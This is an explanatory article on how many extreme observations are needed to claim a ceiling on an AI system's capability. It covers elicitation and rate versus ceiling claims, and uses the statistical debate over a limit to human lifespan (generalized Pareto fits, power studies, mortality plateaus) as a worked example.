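# How many extreme observations are needed before claiming a ceiling on an AI system's capability

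## What does it mean to claim an upper bound from a few extreme observations?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as finding a security flaw in a program or guiding a beginner through a laboratory protocol. Evaluators give the system tasks, let it attempt them under stated conditions and score the results. A single attempt, with given prompts, tools and budget, is called a run. Developers and regulators use the results to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and other organisations use them to judge which tasks they can automate, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

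Some decisions call for an upper bound on a model's capability. For example, a developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards would like to show that the model cannot reach the skill level at which those safeguards become necessary. The policy level is the level an evaluator wants to rule out because a decision depends on it. A model's ceiling is the level it cannot exceed under any attempt of a stated kind, and a ceiling claim is an evaluator's statement that the ceiling is below some stated level. Developers have found such claims hard to make. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

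Part of the trouble is statistical. Only a model's best results bear on its ceiling, and even a large evaluation yields few of those.

### Successes and failures

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, with one avoidable human intervention when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. That single run showed that an agent can do nearly the whole job by itself, but not how often an agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a one-off success may be weak evidence about a typical attempt.

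A failed run shows much less about a model's ability, because a model can fail for unrelated reasons: a clumsy prompt, a missing tool, a small budget, or a login page that blocks automated visitors. Removing such obstacles and getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding (the program around a model that feeds it tools and intermediate results), and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

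A demonstrated success shows that a system's ceiling is at least that high, but not how much higher it could be. For a claim about the ceiling, this kind of evidence is therefore a lower bound, as Barnett and Thiergart call it. Kapoor and colleagues use the opposite term, describing a best-case demonstration as a way to find the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve.

Failures carry some information, but how much depends on how often a capable model would have succeeded under the same procedure. If it would succeed in one run out of ten, 50 straight failures have about one chance in 200, so they give an evaluator good reason to doubt the capability. If it would succeed in only one run out of 10,000, 50 failures are likely whether or not the model is capable. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) expresses this as a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result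 if the model is capable divided by its probability if the model is not. A reproduced success, found by a procedure that gives a false positive one time in 100, has a ratio of 100. For a set of failures, when the question is whether any elicitation procedure could produce the harmful output, Kaur puts the ratio at about 1 whatever the number of runs. The claim that the number of runs doesn't matter is too strong as a general rule, because enough runs would reveal any success rate above zero under the procedure in use, but it holds within evaluators' budgets when successes are rare even in a capable model.

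### Three claims that sound alike

"The model can't do it" may stand for any of these:

1. A rate claim: the model succeeds less often than a stated rate, say in fewer than 1% of runs.
2. A ceiling claim for a stated kind of run: with these prompts, tools and budget, the model's best result stays below a stated level, however many runs anyone makes.
3. An any-elicitation claim: no prompt, tool, further training or larger budget would lift the model above that level.

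A rate claim is the easiest to support. Kaur calculates that 299 independent runs without a success are enough to rule out a rate of 1%, if the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of certifying wrongly. But a model can satisfy a rate claim and still have no useful ceiling. Suppose it passes the policy level in one run out of 10,000. That rate is well below 1%, but an attacker who makes 50,000 runs should expect about five successes.

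To support a ceiling claim for a stated kind of run, evaluators need graded results, such as how many steps of an attack the model completed or how long a task it finished. With pass-or-fail results, the claim would mean that the success rate is exactly zero, which no finite number of failures can establish. Evaluators can also see from graded results how quickly results become rarer as they get higher. If this decline gets steeper and steeper near some level, that is a sign of a limit, and statistical methods for extremes use this pattern.

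A sample of runs cannot by itself support a claim about what a model can do under any elicitation, because each run used a particular one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation as only a claim about a testing configuration. Kaur likewise attributes a harm rate to the model together with the procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol, so the rate can change while the model stays the same. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, found that just rewording the questions of standard benchmarks moved some models' estimated accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points. They conclude that inferring capability from a score requires a theory of what capability is.

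Much of the disagreement about what evaluations can prove comes from confusing these claims. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds. Kaur argues against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and shows that a clean result can be strong evidence. These positions barely conflict, because the first concerns what better elicitation might bring out and the second concerns rates under a fixed procedure. The ceiling claim for a stated kind of run falls between them, and it is the one that the statistics of extremes applies to.

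### Errors, power and confidence bounds

A coin example can explain the terms this section needs from statistical testing. Suppose a tester suspects that a coin favours heads and plans to toss it 20 times. The null hypothesis, the assumption under test, is that the coin is fair. The tester will reject it if 15 or more tosses come up heads.

The tester can make two kinds of error. The first is a false alarm (a type I error), which happens when a fair coin gives 15 or more heads, as it does in about 2% of such series. Testers usually fix the highest rate of false alarms they will accept, commonly 5%, and call it the significance level. A limit of 14 heads would exceed 5%, since a fair coin gives 14 or more heads in almost 6% of series. The second is missing a biased coin (a type II error). A coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives 15 or more heads in only 42% of series, so the tester misses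 it in the other 58%.

Power is the probability that a test rejects its null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true, so it depends on the alternative. Here it is 0.42 if the coin has a 70% chance of heads and 0.80 if it has an 80% chance.

Now suppose 13 heads come up. The tester cannot reject fairness, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the coin is fair, because the 70% coin also stays below 15 heads more than half the time. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this inference among the common misreadings of tests in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They add that high power does not make the inference valid. A tester who accepts the null hypothesis after a test with 90% power does not necessarily have a 10% chance of being wrong.

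A one-sided confidence bound is more informative. It is the largest heads probability that the result does not rule out at the chosen confidence level. For 13 heads in 20 tosses, the 95% upper bound is about 0.82, because a coin with that probability would give 13 heads or fewer in only 5% of such series. If the assumptions hold, including that the tosses are independent, a tester who always reports bounds computed this way will set them too low at most one time in 20.

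The same reasoning applies to a model that fails every time. If its success rate is p, the probability of 20 failures in 20 independent runs is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.139. At 95% confidence, 20 straight failures therefore support the claim that the success rate is below 14%, but no stronger claim about the rate.

### The end of a distribution

The statistical counterpart of a ceiling is the endpoint of a distribution, the largest value the distribution can produce, which may be infinite. Two models can have the same distribution of results up to the 99th percentile, yet above it one model's results soon stop while the other's have no limit. In 100 runs, each model produces on average one result above that percentile, and the results below it don't help tell the models apart.

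Including observations that are not extreme enough can also distort the estimate of a limit. A Dutch team analysed about 285,000 deaths at age 92 or later and concluded that human lifespan has a finite upper limit. In their data, 97% of the people had died at 101 or younger (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021, *Human mortality at extreme age*). The risk of death is still rising at those ages, and a curve fitted mainly to them continues the rise until survival becomes impossible. Belzile, Davison and colleagues re-examined the Dutch data in a 2021 review, *Is there a cap on longevity?*. The evidence for a limit weakened steadily as they dropped the lower ages, and they judged 102 the lowest reasonable age at which to start.

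The remedy is to choose a threshold u, set aside everything below it, and model only the exceedances, meaning the amounts x by which observations lie above u. For a wide class of distributions, exceedances of a high enough threshold approximately follow one family, the generalized Pareto distribution. Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, compare its role for extremes with that of the Gaussian bell curve in the rest of statistics. The probability that an exceedance is at most x is

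$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - (1 + \gamma x/\sigma)_+^{-1/\gamma}, & \gamma \neq 0,\\ 1 - e^{-x/\sigma}, & \gamma = 0, \end{cases}$$

where the plus sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero. The scale σ is a positive number in the units of the measurement and sets how far exceedances typically spread. The shape γ, which some authors write as ξ, decides whether there is an end.

If γ is negative, the bracket shrinks as x grows and reaches zero at x = −σ/γ. x cannot exceed this value, so the endpoint on the original scale is u − σ/γ. The headroom is the distance from the threshold to the endpoint in units of σ, which equals −1/γ. If γ is zero or positive, the endpoint is infinite.

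Another way to see the difference is through the hazard, the rate at which observations that have got as far as x stop there. For this family it is

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma + \gamma x}.$$

In lifespan research, the hazard is the momentary risk of death for someone who has already lived x years past the threshold. The hazard rises to infinity at the endpoint if γ is negative, stays constant if γ = 0, which gives the exponential distribution, and falls if γ is positive.

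The numbers show how similar the cases look near the threshold. With σ = 1 and γ = −0.1, the endpoint lies 10 above the threshold. Out of 1,000 exceedances, the average number that go further than a given distance is:

| Distance above the threshold | γ = −0.1 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 349 | 368 | 386 |
| 2 | 107 | 135 | 162 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| 10 | 0 (impossible) | 0.05 | 1 |

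At a distance of 5, the hazards already differ widely, at 2, 1 and 0.67, but hardly any observations get that far. In a sample of 50 exceedances, the chance that all of them stay below 5 is 95% for γ = −0.1, 71% for γ = 0 and 42% for γ = 0.1. An evaluator who sees nothing above 5 in such a sample has therefore learned rather little about whether there is an upper bound at 10.

Raising the threshold makes the model more trustworthy but leaves a smaller sample. In Italian records, Belzile and colleagues had 3,836 people who lived past 105 and estimated γ = −0.05, with a standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) of 0.02. With their scale of 1.67 years, the formula gives an endpoint of about 138 years. Above 110, they had 88 people and an estimate of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.17, which is compatible with either a finite limit or no limit.

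A distribution with an infinite endpoint can still make very large values extremely unlikely. Belzile and colleagues estimate that past about 108 a person has roughly an even chance of surviving each further year, with no sign that the chance falls with age. On that model no age is impossible, but a person aged 110 has less than a one in a million chance of reaching 130, about the same as a fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row. So when a fitted distribution makes a level extremely unlikely, that supports a claim about how rarely the level is reached, not a claim that it is a ceiling.

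Human lifespan is the model case because the data are unusually good and the mistakes are well documented. Age has a clear unit, and researchers check the records of individual people; the August 2021 release of the International Database on Longevity held 1,119 validated lifetimes of 110 years or more. Researchers also know the sampling frame, the rule that decides which cases can enter the dataset. Rootzén and Zholud got a limit of 116 years when they fitted the Japanese records without allowing for the frame, but their estimate no longer showed a limit once they allowed for it. Researchers also asked whether their samples were large enough to reveal a limit if one existed, and Belzile and colleagues concluded on that basis that any limit below about 130 years was implausible.

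## How did a power calculation make a lifespan limit below 130 years implausible?

In 2016 Dong, Milholland and Vijg argued in *Nature* that human lifespan has a fixed natural limit, based partly on a decline after 1995 in the highest age at death recorded each year. Rootzén and Zholud attributed this decline to how the data were combined. The records came from four countries that had collected them over different periods, so the number of recorded deaths past age 110 varied from 0 to 42 a year. That number fell after 1995, and the yearly maximum fell with it because fewer people had a chance to set a record.

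Rootzén and Zholud used data on 566 people who had lived past 110 and whose ages had passed the strictest level of checking. They estimated the shape parameter γ at −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.06, so the data were compatible with γ = 0, which means a constant risk of death after 110. Under that model, people live another 1.34 years on average after 110 and have a 47% chance of surviving each further year. In the preprint, they concluded that "there is no finite upper limit to the human lifespan", but in the published version they wrote only that the data do not support a finite limit.

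The cautious wording is right because a sample of 566 people could not rule out a limit at the existing record, let alone one a few years higher. If γ were −0.12 and average survival stayed at 1.34 years, the endpoint would be about 122.5 years. That is almost exactly the age of the oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment of France, who lived 122 years and 164 days.

In 2021, Belzile and colleagues, including Rootzén and Zholud, tested again for a limit on human lifespan, using data on about four times as many people. They also calculated how often their test would have detected a limit of 125, 130 or 135 years if one existed.

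### The people in the sample

Italy's national statistics institute supplied records of everyone in the country who was 105 or older at some time from 2009 to 2015. Of these people, 415 lived past 108. In a 2020 preprint, Belzile and colleagues counted 94 of the 415 as still alive when the collection period ended. The lifetimes of those 94 are censored, meaning that the data give only a minimum for each.

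The French records cover people who died from 1987 to 2016. They include 1,204 people who lived past 108, Calment among them. They omit anyone who passed 108 but was still alive at the end of 2016, so the data are truncated, and the analysis has to correct for that.

A further 800 people, all of whom lived past 110, came from the International Database on Longevity (IDL). They do not overlap with the French data, because this part of the analysis left out the IDL's French and Japanese records, according to the documentation of *Code accompanying the paper "Human mortality at extreme age"*. The counts are consistent with this. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* (Pearce and Raftery, 2021) used the same release of the database and counted 1,119 people, of whom 241 were in the French records and 78 in the Japanese, which leaves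 800 from other countries. These 800 do not overlap with the Italian data either, because the IDL had removed its Italian records for privacy reasons.

The pooled test used 2,419 people. Fewer than half of them, 1,129, lived past 110: 88 in the Italian data, 241 in the French data and the 800 from the IDL.

Belzile and colleagues started at 108 in Italy and France because the risk of death is still rising before that age. They tested how well a constant risk of death fits the data using a p-value, the probability of data at least this far from the model if the model is true. For everyone past 105, the fit was poor, with a p-value of 0.04 in Italy and less than one in a million in France. For people past 108, the p-value was 0.82 in Italy and 0.60 in France. Pearce and Raftery got 0.53 for the whole IDL release above 110. With the three datasets pooled, the estimated chance of surviving one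 more year is 49% (confidence interval 47% to 50%).

### Simulating a limit

A constant hazard would mean that there is no limit. But a slowly rising hazard, which does end in a limit, might look constant in a sample of this size. To find out how often it would, Belzile and colleagues simulated datasets in which a limit exists. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an endpoint ι (the Greek letter iota), say 130 years.
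2. For each real dataset, find the scale σ that fits best given that endpoint. The shape then follows from γ = −σ/(ι − u), where u is the threshold. With u = 108 and a scale of about 1.5 years, a limit of 130 implies γ of about −0.07.
3. Keep each person's real dates: when they were born, when they passed the threshold, and when the collection period began and ended.
4. Draw a new lifetime for each person from the distribution with the limit. In the Italian data, cut off any lifetime that runs past the end of the collection period and mark it as censored. In the other two datasets, draw only lifetimes that end within the period.
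5. Test whether the simulated data reject γ = 0.
6. Repeat with fresh lifetimes. The share of simulated datasets that reject γ = 0 is the power of the test against a limit at 130.

The third step bases the answer on the sample the team had. A formula that assumed 415 complete lifetimes would overstate what the Italian data can show, since almost a quarter of the lifetimes are incomplete. The second step matters because a limit at 130 fits the real data best with one particular scale, and simulations with another scale would describe a population with a death rate different from the one in the records.

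For the pooled test, Belzile and colleagues assumed one endpoint for all three datasets but let each have its own scale. They reasoned that a biological limit should be the same for all humans, while death rates can differ with social and medical conditions.

The test compares two fits to the same data. One has a finite endpoint and the other is exponential, with no endpoint. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the probability (strictly, the probability density) that a fitted model gives to the data. The test statistic is

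$$r = -\sqrt{2\,(\ell_{\text{finite}} - \ell_{\text{exponential}})}.$$

The further r lies below zero, the better the finite endpoint fits by comparison, and the stronger the evidence for a limit. Under the textbook approximation, r follows a standard normal distribution if there is no limit. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then reject the hypothesis of no limit whenever r is below −1.645.

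Belzile and colleagues checked approximations of this kind by simulating datasets with γ = 0. They found that a closely related statistic, the estimated shape divided by its standard error, was skewed towards negative values, which suggest a limit. One reason is that the standard error is smaller when the estimated shape is negative, so an estimate of −0.08 gives a statistic further from zero than an estimate of +0.08 does. With the textbook cut-off, the test would wrongly detect a limit in more than 5% of samples without one.

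A test that reports limits too readily will also detect more of the real ones, which would have inflated the power. For the power study, the team therefore took the cut-off from the simulated distribution instead of the normal one, so that 5% of the datasets with no limit fell beyond it. The tests on the real data relied on the normal approximation, and the team describes them as too liberal, meaning that their true rate of false alarms is higher than the stated one. This makes the lack of a rejection above age 108 more convincing, because even a test biased towards finding a limit did not find one.

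### The power against each limit

No one in the data lived past Calment's 122 years, so it may seem odd that a test could detect a limit at 130. It works because a limit would thin out the numbers well before anyone reached it. Consider 1,204 people past the age of 108 who live another 1.41 years on average, as in the French data, and ignore truncation. The generalized Pareto distribution then gives these expected numbers of survivors:

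| Age reached | No limit | Limit at 130 | Limit at 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 71 | 64 | 62 |
| 115 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

The test has to pick up differences of this size against the play of chance. A sample without a limit could easily have only five people past 115, and a sample with a limit at 130 could have eight. The following table shows how often the test succeeds, according to Belzile and colleagues:

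| Data | People | Limit at 125 | Limit at 130 | Limit at 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, above 108 | 415 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| France, above 108 | 1,204 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| IDL, above 110 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| All three pooled | 2,419 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

A test on the Italian data alone would miss a limit at 130 years about two times out of three. Even a test on the French data would miss it in 40% of samples, so no single country's data could have supported a strong conclusion. Only the pooled test has high power at 130, and it assumes that everyone has the same limit.

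Belzile and colleagues also ran a version without that assumption. They tested the shape in each of the three datasets separately and counted a rejection in any of them as a rejection overall. The power was above 0.8 for any γ below −0.065, and 0.97 for γ = −0.09. At those two values of γ, the headroom is about 15 and 11 times the scale. With a threshold of 108 years and a scale of roughly 1.5 years, the endpoints would be about 131 and 125 years, so the two versions give similar results.

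The 2020 preprint shows how much extra data increased the power of the test. Belzile and colleagues were then using an older release of the IDL with 566 people, and fewer after removing the French. The power of the pooled test was 0.96 for a limit at 125, 0.80 at 130 and 0.64 at 135. The newer release added more than 230 people, which made the pooled sample at least a tenth larger. The chance of missing a limit fell from 20% to 12% at 130, and from 36% to 28% at 135. The Italian and French figures hardly changed between the two versions, so nearly all of the improvement came from the IDL.

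### From power to plausibility

A power of 0.88 doesn't mean that there is a 12% chance of a limit at 130. The 12% is how often the test would miss such a limit if it existed. To get from there to a judgment about the limit, one has to compare this figure with how often the test finds nothing when there is nothing to find. For a test with 5% false alarms, that is 95% of the time. The ratio of the two is

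$$\frac{P(\text{no rejection} \mid \text{no limit})}{P(\text{no rejection} \mid \text{limit at } \iota)} = \frac{0.95}{1 - \text{power}(\iota)}.$$

A failure to reject is about 8 times more likely (0.95/0.12) if human life has no limit than if it has a limit at 130. The ratio is 95 for a limit at 125 and 3.4 for a limit at 135. The ratio for 125 is sensitive to rounding, because a published power of 0.99 could be rounded from anything between 0.985 and 0.995, which would put the ratio between 63 and 190. With the data in the preprint, the ratios for limits at 125, 130 and 135 would have been about 24, 5 and 2.6.

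Lower limits are easier to detect, so the ratio is higher than 8 for every limit below 130, and the calculation can count against all of them at once. Above 130, the evidence weakens gradually. In their 2021 review, Belzile and colleagues used the earlier data to estimate a power of just over 50% for a limit of 140, which makes the ratio only about 2. The cutoff of 130 is a judgment about roughly where the power becomes high enough to call a limit implausible, and a stricter reader might prefer 125.

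How much the result should change someone's belief also depends on what they believed before. Someone who considered only a limit at 130 and no limit, and thought them equally likely, should now give the limit a probability of about 11%. For a limit at 135, the probability would be 23%. A biologist who had been 90% sure of a limit at 130 would still give it slightly better than even odds. "Implausible" is a fair word for limits around 125, but somewhat strong for limits just below 130 if there are good independent reasons to expect one. All of these figures assume that the generalized Pareto model holds right up to the limit.

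The ratio depends only on whether the test rejected, not on how close it came. A confidence interval for the limit uses more of the information in the data. In the review, Belzile and colleagues computed such intervals by fitting a common endpoint to a collection that also included Dutch and Japanese records, whose individual ages nobody had validated. For people past 108, the best estimate of the limit was about 147 years, with a 95% interval from 133 to beyond 180. For people past 110, the interval started at about 131 and had no apparent upper end.

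Even for the data from age 105 upwards, where the rising hazard leads to a finite estimate of about 135 years, the interval started at 131. The choice of threshold therefore has little effect on the lower end of the interval but a large effect on the upper end. Both analyses used Italian, French and other IDL records, so the intervals are not independent of the power study, but they agree with its conclusion.

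The best estimate of a limit is much less reliable than the lower end of the interval. Belzile and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated datasets modelled on the Japanese records, each with 513 people and a true limit of 124.3 years. The estimated limits tended to be too low, so a researcher who fitted the distribution and reported its endpoint would tend to announce a limit that real lifetimes could exceed. The errors were so lopsided that a conventional interval, with equal margins on either side of the estimate, would be extremely poor.

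### Twenty heads in a row

Even if no limit exists below 130, a person aged 110 is no likelier to live that long than a fair coin is to land heads 20 times in a row. The chance that somebody gets there depends on how many people try. If N people reach 110 and each has the same constant hazard, the probability that none of them lives more than x further years is

The chance that somebody gets there depends on how many people try. If N people reach 110 and each has the same constant hazard, the probability that none of them lives more than x further years is

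$$(1 - e^{-x/\sigma})^N.$$

Rootzén and Zholud used this formula to forecast the record age for 2018 to 2042 in western Europe, North America and Japan. They expected 2,974 people to die past 110 if the numbers grew linearly, and 18,717 if they grew exponentially. Even with the larger number, the chance of a record above 128 was only about 3%, or as high as 19% at the upper ends of their confidence intervals.

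Pearce and Raftery extended the forecast to 2100. They combined the constant hazard with projections of how many people will reach 110 in the 13 countries that the IDL covers, and allowed for uncertainty in both. They put the probability that someone reaches 126 this century at 89%, with 44% for 128 and 13% for 130. By the formula above, these figures correspond to roughly 300,000 people reaching 110. The hazard is much the same in both forecasts, so the larger number of people explains most of why reaching 128 looked very unlikely by 2042 but has almost an even chance by 2100.

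The forecast assumes that mortality after 110 stays flat with age and does not improve over time, so a medical advance could make the forecast too low. Under these assumptions, the probability that anyone reaches 134 this century is below 1%, and the probability that anyone reaches 140 is about one in 8,000. If there were a limit at 135, we probably couldn't detect it from the record ages of the next 75 years, because almost nobody would be expected to reach that age even without a limit.

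## Was the lifespan test able to find a limit if there was one?

The pooled test had an 88% chance of detecting a limit at 130 years in simulations, which assumed that all ages were recorded correctly and that lifespans beyond age 108 (110 in the IDL) followed the generalized Pareto distribution exactly. Critics have questioned both assumptions, and some doubt that samples of this size can show anything about the risk of death at such ages.

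Much of the dispute is about whether there is a mortality plateau, an age after which the risk of death stops rising. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that adult death rates grow by a constant percentage with each year of age. The Gompertz hazard, x years past some starting age, is

$$h(x) = a\,e^{bx},$$

where a is the hazard at the starting age and b is its growth rate. Barbi, Lagona and colleagues (2018), in *The Plateau of Human Mortality*, estimated b for the 3,836 Italians past 105. They got 0.013 with a standard error of 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas Italian women aged 65 to 80 had a growth rate of about 0.10. They concluded that the hazard is essentially constant after 105.

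### Would a small sample show a plateau anyway?

Camarda (2022), in *The curse of the plateau*, simulated lifetimes from known mortality patterns, using sample sizes like those now available, and checked which pattern a statistician would identify. Before age 110, only a Gompertz increase was detectable. After 110, a plateau regularly described the data best, however complex the true pattern was. Bad records cannot explain this, because the lifetimes were simulated.

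This weakens any argument of the form "we found no evidence against a plateau". If a sample gives that result whether or not the plateau exists, the result is hardly evidence for one. For the 241 French people who lived past 110, the usual large-sample approximation puts the standard error of b at about h/√n, or 0.046 for a hazard of 0.72. If the hazard rose by 5% a year, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss the rise about 70% of the time. Finding no rise would be only 1.3 times as likely under a plateau as under a 5% rise (0.95/0.71).

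Measuring the test's power against a specific limit answers part of this objection, because the limit determines how steeply the hazard has to rise. With a limit at 130 and a scale of 1.5 years at age 108, the hazard must rise from 0.67 at 108 to 0.98 at 115 and 1.47 at 120. The pooled sample of 2,419 people is large enough to detect this rise in most cases. Camarda's result is therefore compatible with the power study, because the samples are too small to identify the shape of the hazard curve after 110 but can still provide evidence against a rise steep enough to imply a limit by 130.

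However, the answer depends heavily on people who died at 108 or 109. Only 1,129 people in the pooled sample lived past 110. Scaling up from the test on the IDL, which had a power of 0.51 with 800 people, suggests that a test on those 1,129 alone would have a power of roughly 0.6. Failing to reject the no-limit hypothesis would then be less than three times as likely if there were no limit as if the limit were 130, compared with eight times for the full sample.

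The power study also avoids a mistake that statisticians often warn against, which is to compute power at the effect one has just observed. Suppose an estimate lies z standard errors from zero in the direction of the alternative. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the power at that estimate is

$$\Phi(z - 1.645),$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. This depends only on z, and so does the p-value, so the calculation adds no information. It also gives less than 50% for every result that falls short of significance. For the French data above 108, Belzile and colleagues estimated γ at −0.02 with a standard error of 0.03 in their preprint. The power at that estimate is about 16%, which would suggest a hopelessly weak test. Yet the same test has a power of 0.82 against a limit at 125. They computed power at stated limits instead, so their figures do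 describe what the sample could have revealed.

### Which ages belong in the sample?

The Dutch team that found a limit started at a low age so that it could use data on thousands of old people instead of just the few oldest (Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan, 2019, *Limits to human life span through extreme value theory*). The team analysed 30 years of deaths and found a limit for men and for women in every year, with no trend, although the number of people reaching 95 almost tripled. The estimated limits averaged 115.7 years and the highest was 123.7, according to *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (Robben and Kleinow, 2026). People in other countries have lived longer than the average limit, including Kane Tanaka of Japan, who was alive at 118 in April 2021.

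A low threshold can make it look as if there is a limit when none exists, because the shape that best fits the data above that threshold can differ from the shape at the extreme end. Statisticians call this the penultimate effect.

It is easiest to see in the reciprocal of the hazard. For the generalized Pareto distribution, 1/h(x) = σ + γx, a straight line that reaches zero at the endpoint if γ is negative. For a Gompertz hazard, 1/h(x) is a curve that falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution above a threshold u roughly replaces this curve with its tangent at u. The tangent does reach zero, at a distance of

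$$\frac{1/h(u)}{b/h(u)} = \frac{1}{b}$$

beyond the threshold. If the hazard grows by 5% a year, the apparent limit is therefore about 20 years above whatever threshold the analyst picks: 125 for a threshold of 105, and 130 for a threshold of 110. A limit that moves up by a year every time the threshold does is a product of the method.

The real data show a similar drift. These are the estimates of γ from the preprint, with standard errors in brackets (its French counts differ slightly from the published ones):

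| Threshold | People, Italy | γ, Italy | People, France | γ, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 3,836 | −0.05 (0.02) | 9,835 | −0.06 (0.01) |
| 106 | 1,874 | −0.07 (0.03) | 5,034 | −0.04 (0.01) |
| 107 | 947 | −0.02 (0.04) | 2,472 | −0.04 (0.02) |
| 108 | 415 | −0.01 (0.06) | 1,210 | −0.02 (0.03) |
| 109 | 198 | 0.03 (0.09) | 550 | 0.02 (0.05) |
| 110 | 88 | 0.12 (0.17) | 240 | 0.05 (0.07) |

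Raising the threshold by a year roughly halves the sample, so any test will eventually stop rejecting γ = 0 because too few people are left. That would be a poor reason to believe in a constant hazard. But here the estimates themselves move towards zero and past it, which losing data would not tend to cause. The six rows are weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be, because the people above each threshold are also counted at every lower one.

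In their 2021 review, Belzile and colleagues fitted the Dutch records with a model in which the shape parameter γ can change at ages 98, 101, 104 and 107. The estimates of γ rose steadily with age. A model with a single γ from 98 or 101 upwards fitted significantly worse, while one with a single γ from 104 upwards fitted about as well.

In the review's pooled data, whether there appears to be a limit depends on the choice of threshold. With a threshold of 105 years, the 95% interval for the limit ends at about 143 years, which suggests that a limit exists. With a threshold of 110, the interval has no upper end, so it doesn't rule out there being no limit. The lower end is above 130 in both cases, so the choice matters little when testing for a limit below 130.

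A threshold of age 108 may still be too low. Among 510 people in England and Wales who lived past 108, a constant hazard fitted badly (p = 0.006). The fit became acceptable only when the threshold was raised to 109, which left 225 people. The review suggests a threshold of about 109, which would cut the Italian and French samples by more than half. A threshold that is too low tends to create false limits, so it can't explain why the pooled test found none. But it would make the power figures less certain, because they assume that one generalized Pareto curve holds from 108.

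Robben and Kleinow again found a finite limit, using complete population records for Belgium and the Netherlands from 1995 to 2022. They set the threshold at age 100, which left 22,170 Belgians and 26,945 Dutch people, and corrected for truncation and censoring. The estimates of γ were −0.134 for Belgium and −0.114 for the Netherlands, with intervals far from zero, and the median estimated limits were 117.3 and 117.7 years.

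These samples are large, but only about 3% of the people in them were still under observation after age 106. Robben and Kleinow checked the fit up to the 99.9th percentile of the exceedances and found close agreement. On their fitted curves, that percentile is around age 111, so the check covers little of the range where the limit is supposed to lie.

The subgroup results are another reason for doubt. The model allowed the scale to differ between groups, and the estimated limit for widowed Belgian women with primary education was 115.7 years for those in institutions at age 100 and 120.7 for those living alone. It is hard to see how a fixed biological limit could depend on living arrangements. More likely, people who still live alone at 100 are healthier, and the fitted endpoint reflects death rates just after 100.

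### Can the risk rise for ever without a limit?

French researchers have come to doubt that the plateau exists. Dang, Camarda and colleagues (2023), in *The question of the human mortality plateau*, followed 3,789 French people from age 105 until all of them had died. They adapted the method that Barbi and colleagues had used in Italy, but found that the hazard's growth rate was significantly above zero in every version of the model. Camarda, Meslé and colleagues (2024), in *Mortality above age 105*, also found a rising hazard in a larger French dataset of 14,467 deaths at 105 or later. They estimated that the hazard starts at 0.576 and grows by 5% a year, with a 95% interval from about 3.8% to 6.2%, and a Gompertz hazard fitted far better than a constant one. In a 2025 conference abstract on the updated French data, the team again reported that the Gompertz hazard fitted better.

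This differs from the power study, which found a constant hazard in France, but the two analyses fitted different age ranges. From 105 upwards, the preprint's own Gompertz fit for France gives a growth rate of 4.7% a year, very close to the newer estimate. From 108 upwards it gives 1.4%, with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, which is compatible with no growth and, narrowly, with 5%. Only 12% of the French people who passed 105 also passed 108, so a curve fitted from 105 mostly describes mortality between those ages. The French studies are therefore good evidence against a plateau that begins at 105, but they provide much less evidence about whether one begins at 108.

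The Italian result is fragile for the same reason. In the data Barbi and colleagues used, 90% of the time at risk came before age 108, and Newman (2018) showed in *Plane inclinations* that the plateau was sensitive to the age range they selected.

Suppose the French hazard does go on rising by 5% a year. That still wouldn't mean there is a limit. The probability of surviving x years past the starting age is

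$$S(x) = \exp\left\{-\frac{a}{b}\left(e^{bx} - 1\right)\right\},$$

which is tiny at high ages but never zero. For a limit to exist, the hazard has to climb so fast that its total becomes infinite by some finite age. The generalized Pareto hazard does this when γ is negative, and the Gompertz hazard does not.

Whether lifespan has a limit may matter less in practice than the shape of the curve. A person aged 110 has about one chance in 100 billion of reaching 130 under the French estimates and about one in a million if the hazard is constant, though neither distribution has an endpoint. If 300,000 people reached 110 this century, the chance that any of them would reach 130 would be about three in a million under the French estimates. Pearce and Raftery's forecast, which assumes a constant hazard, put it at 13%.

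The power figures therefore apply to only one family of curves. Rejecting a constant hazard in favour of a rising one does not establish a limit, since the true hazard might follow a Gompertz curve, which rises with age but implies no maximum lifespan. If the test fails to reject a constant hazard, that is evidence only against limits near which the hazard rises as it does in a generalized Pareto distribution.

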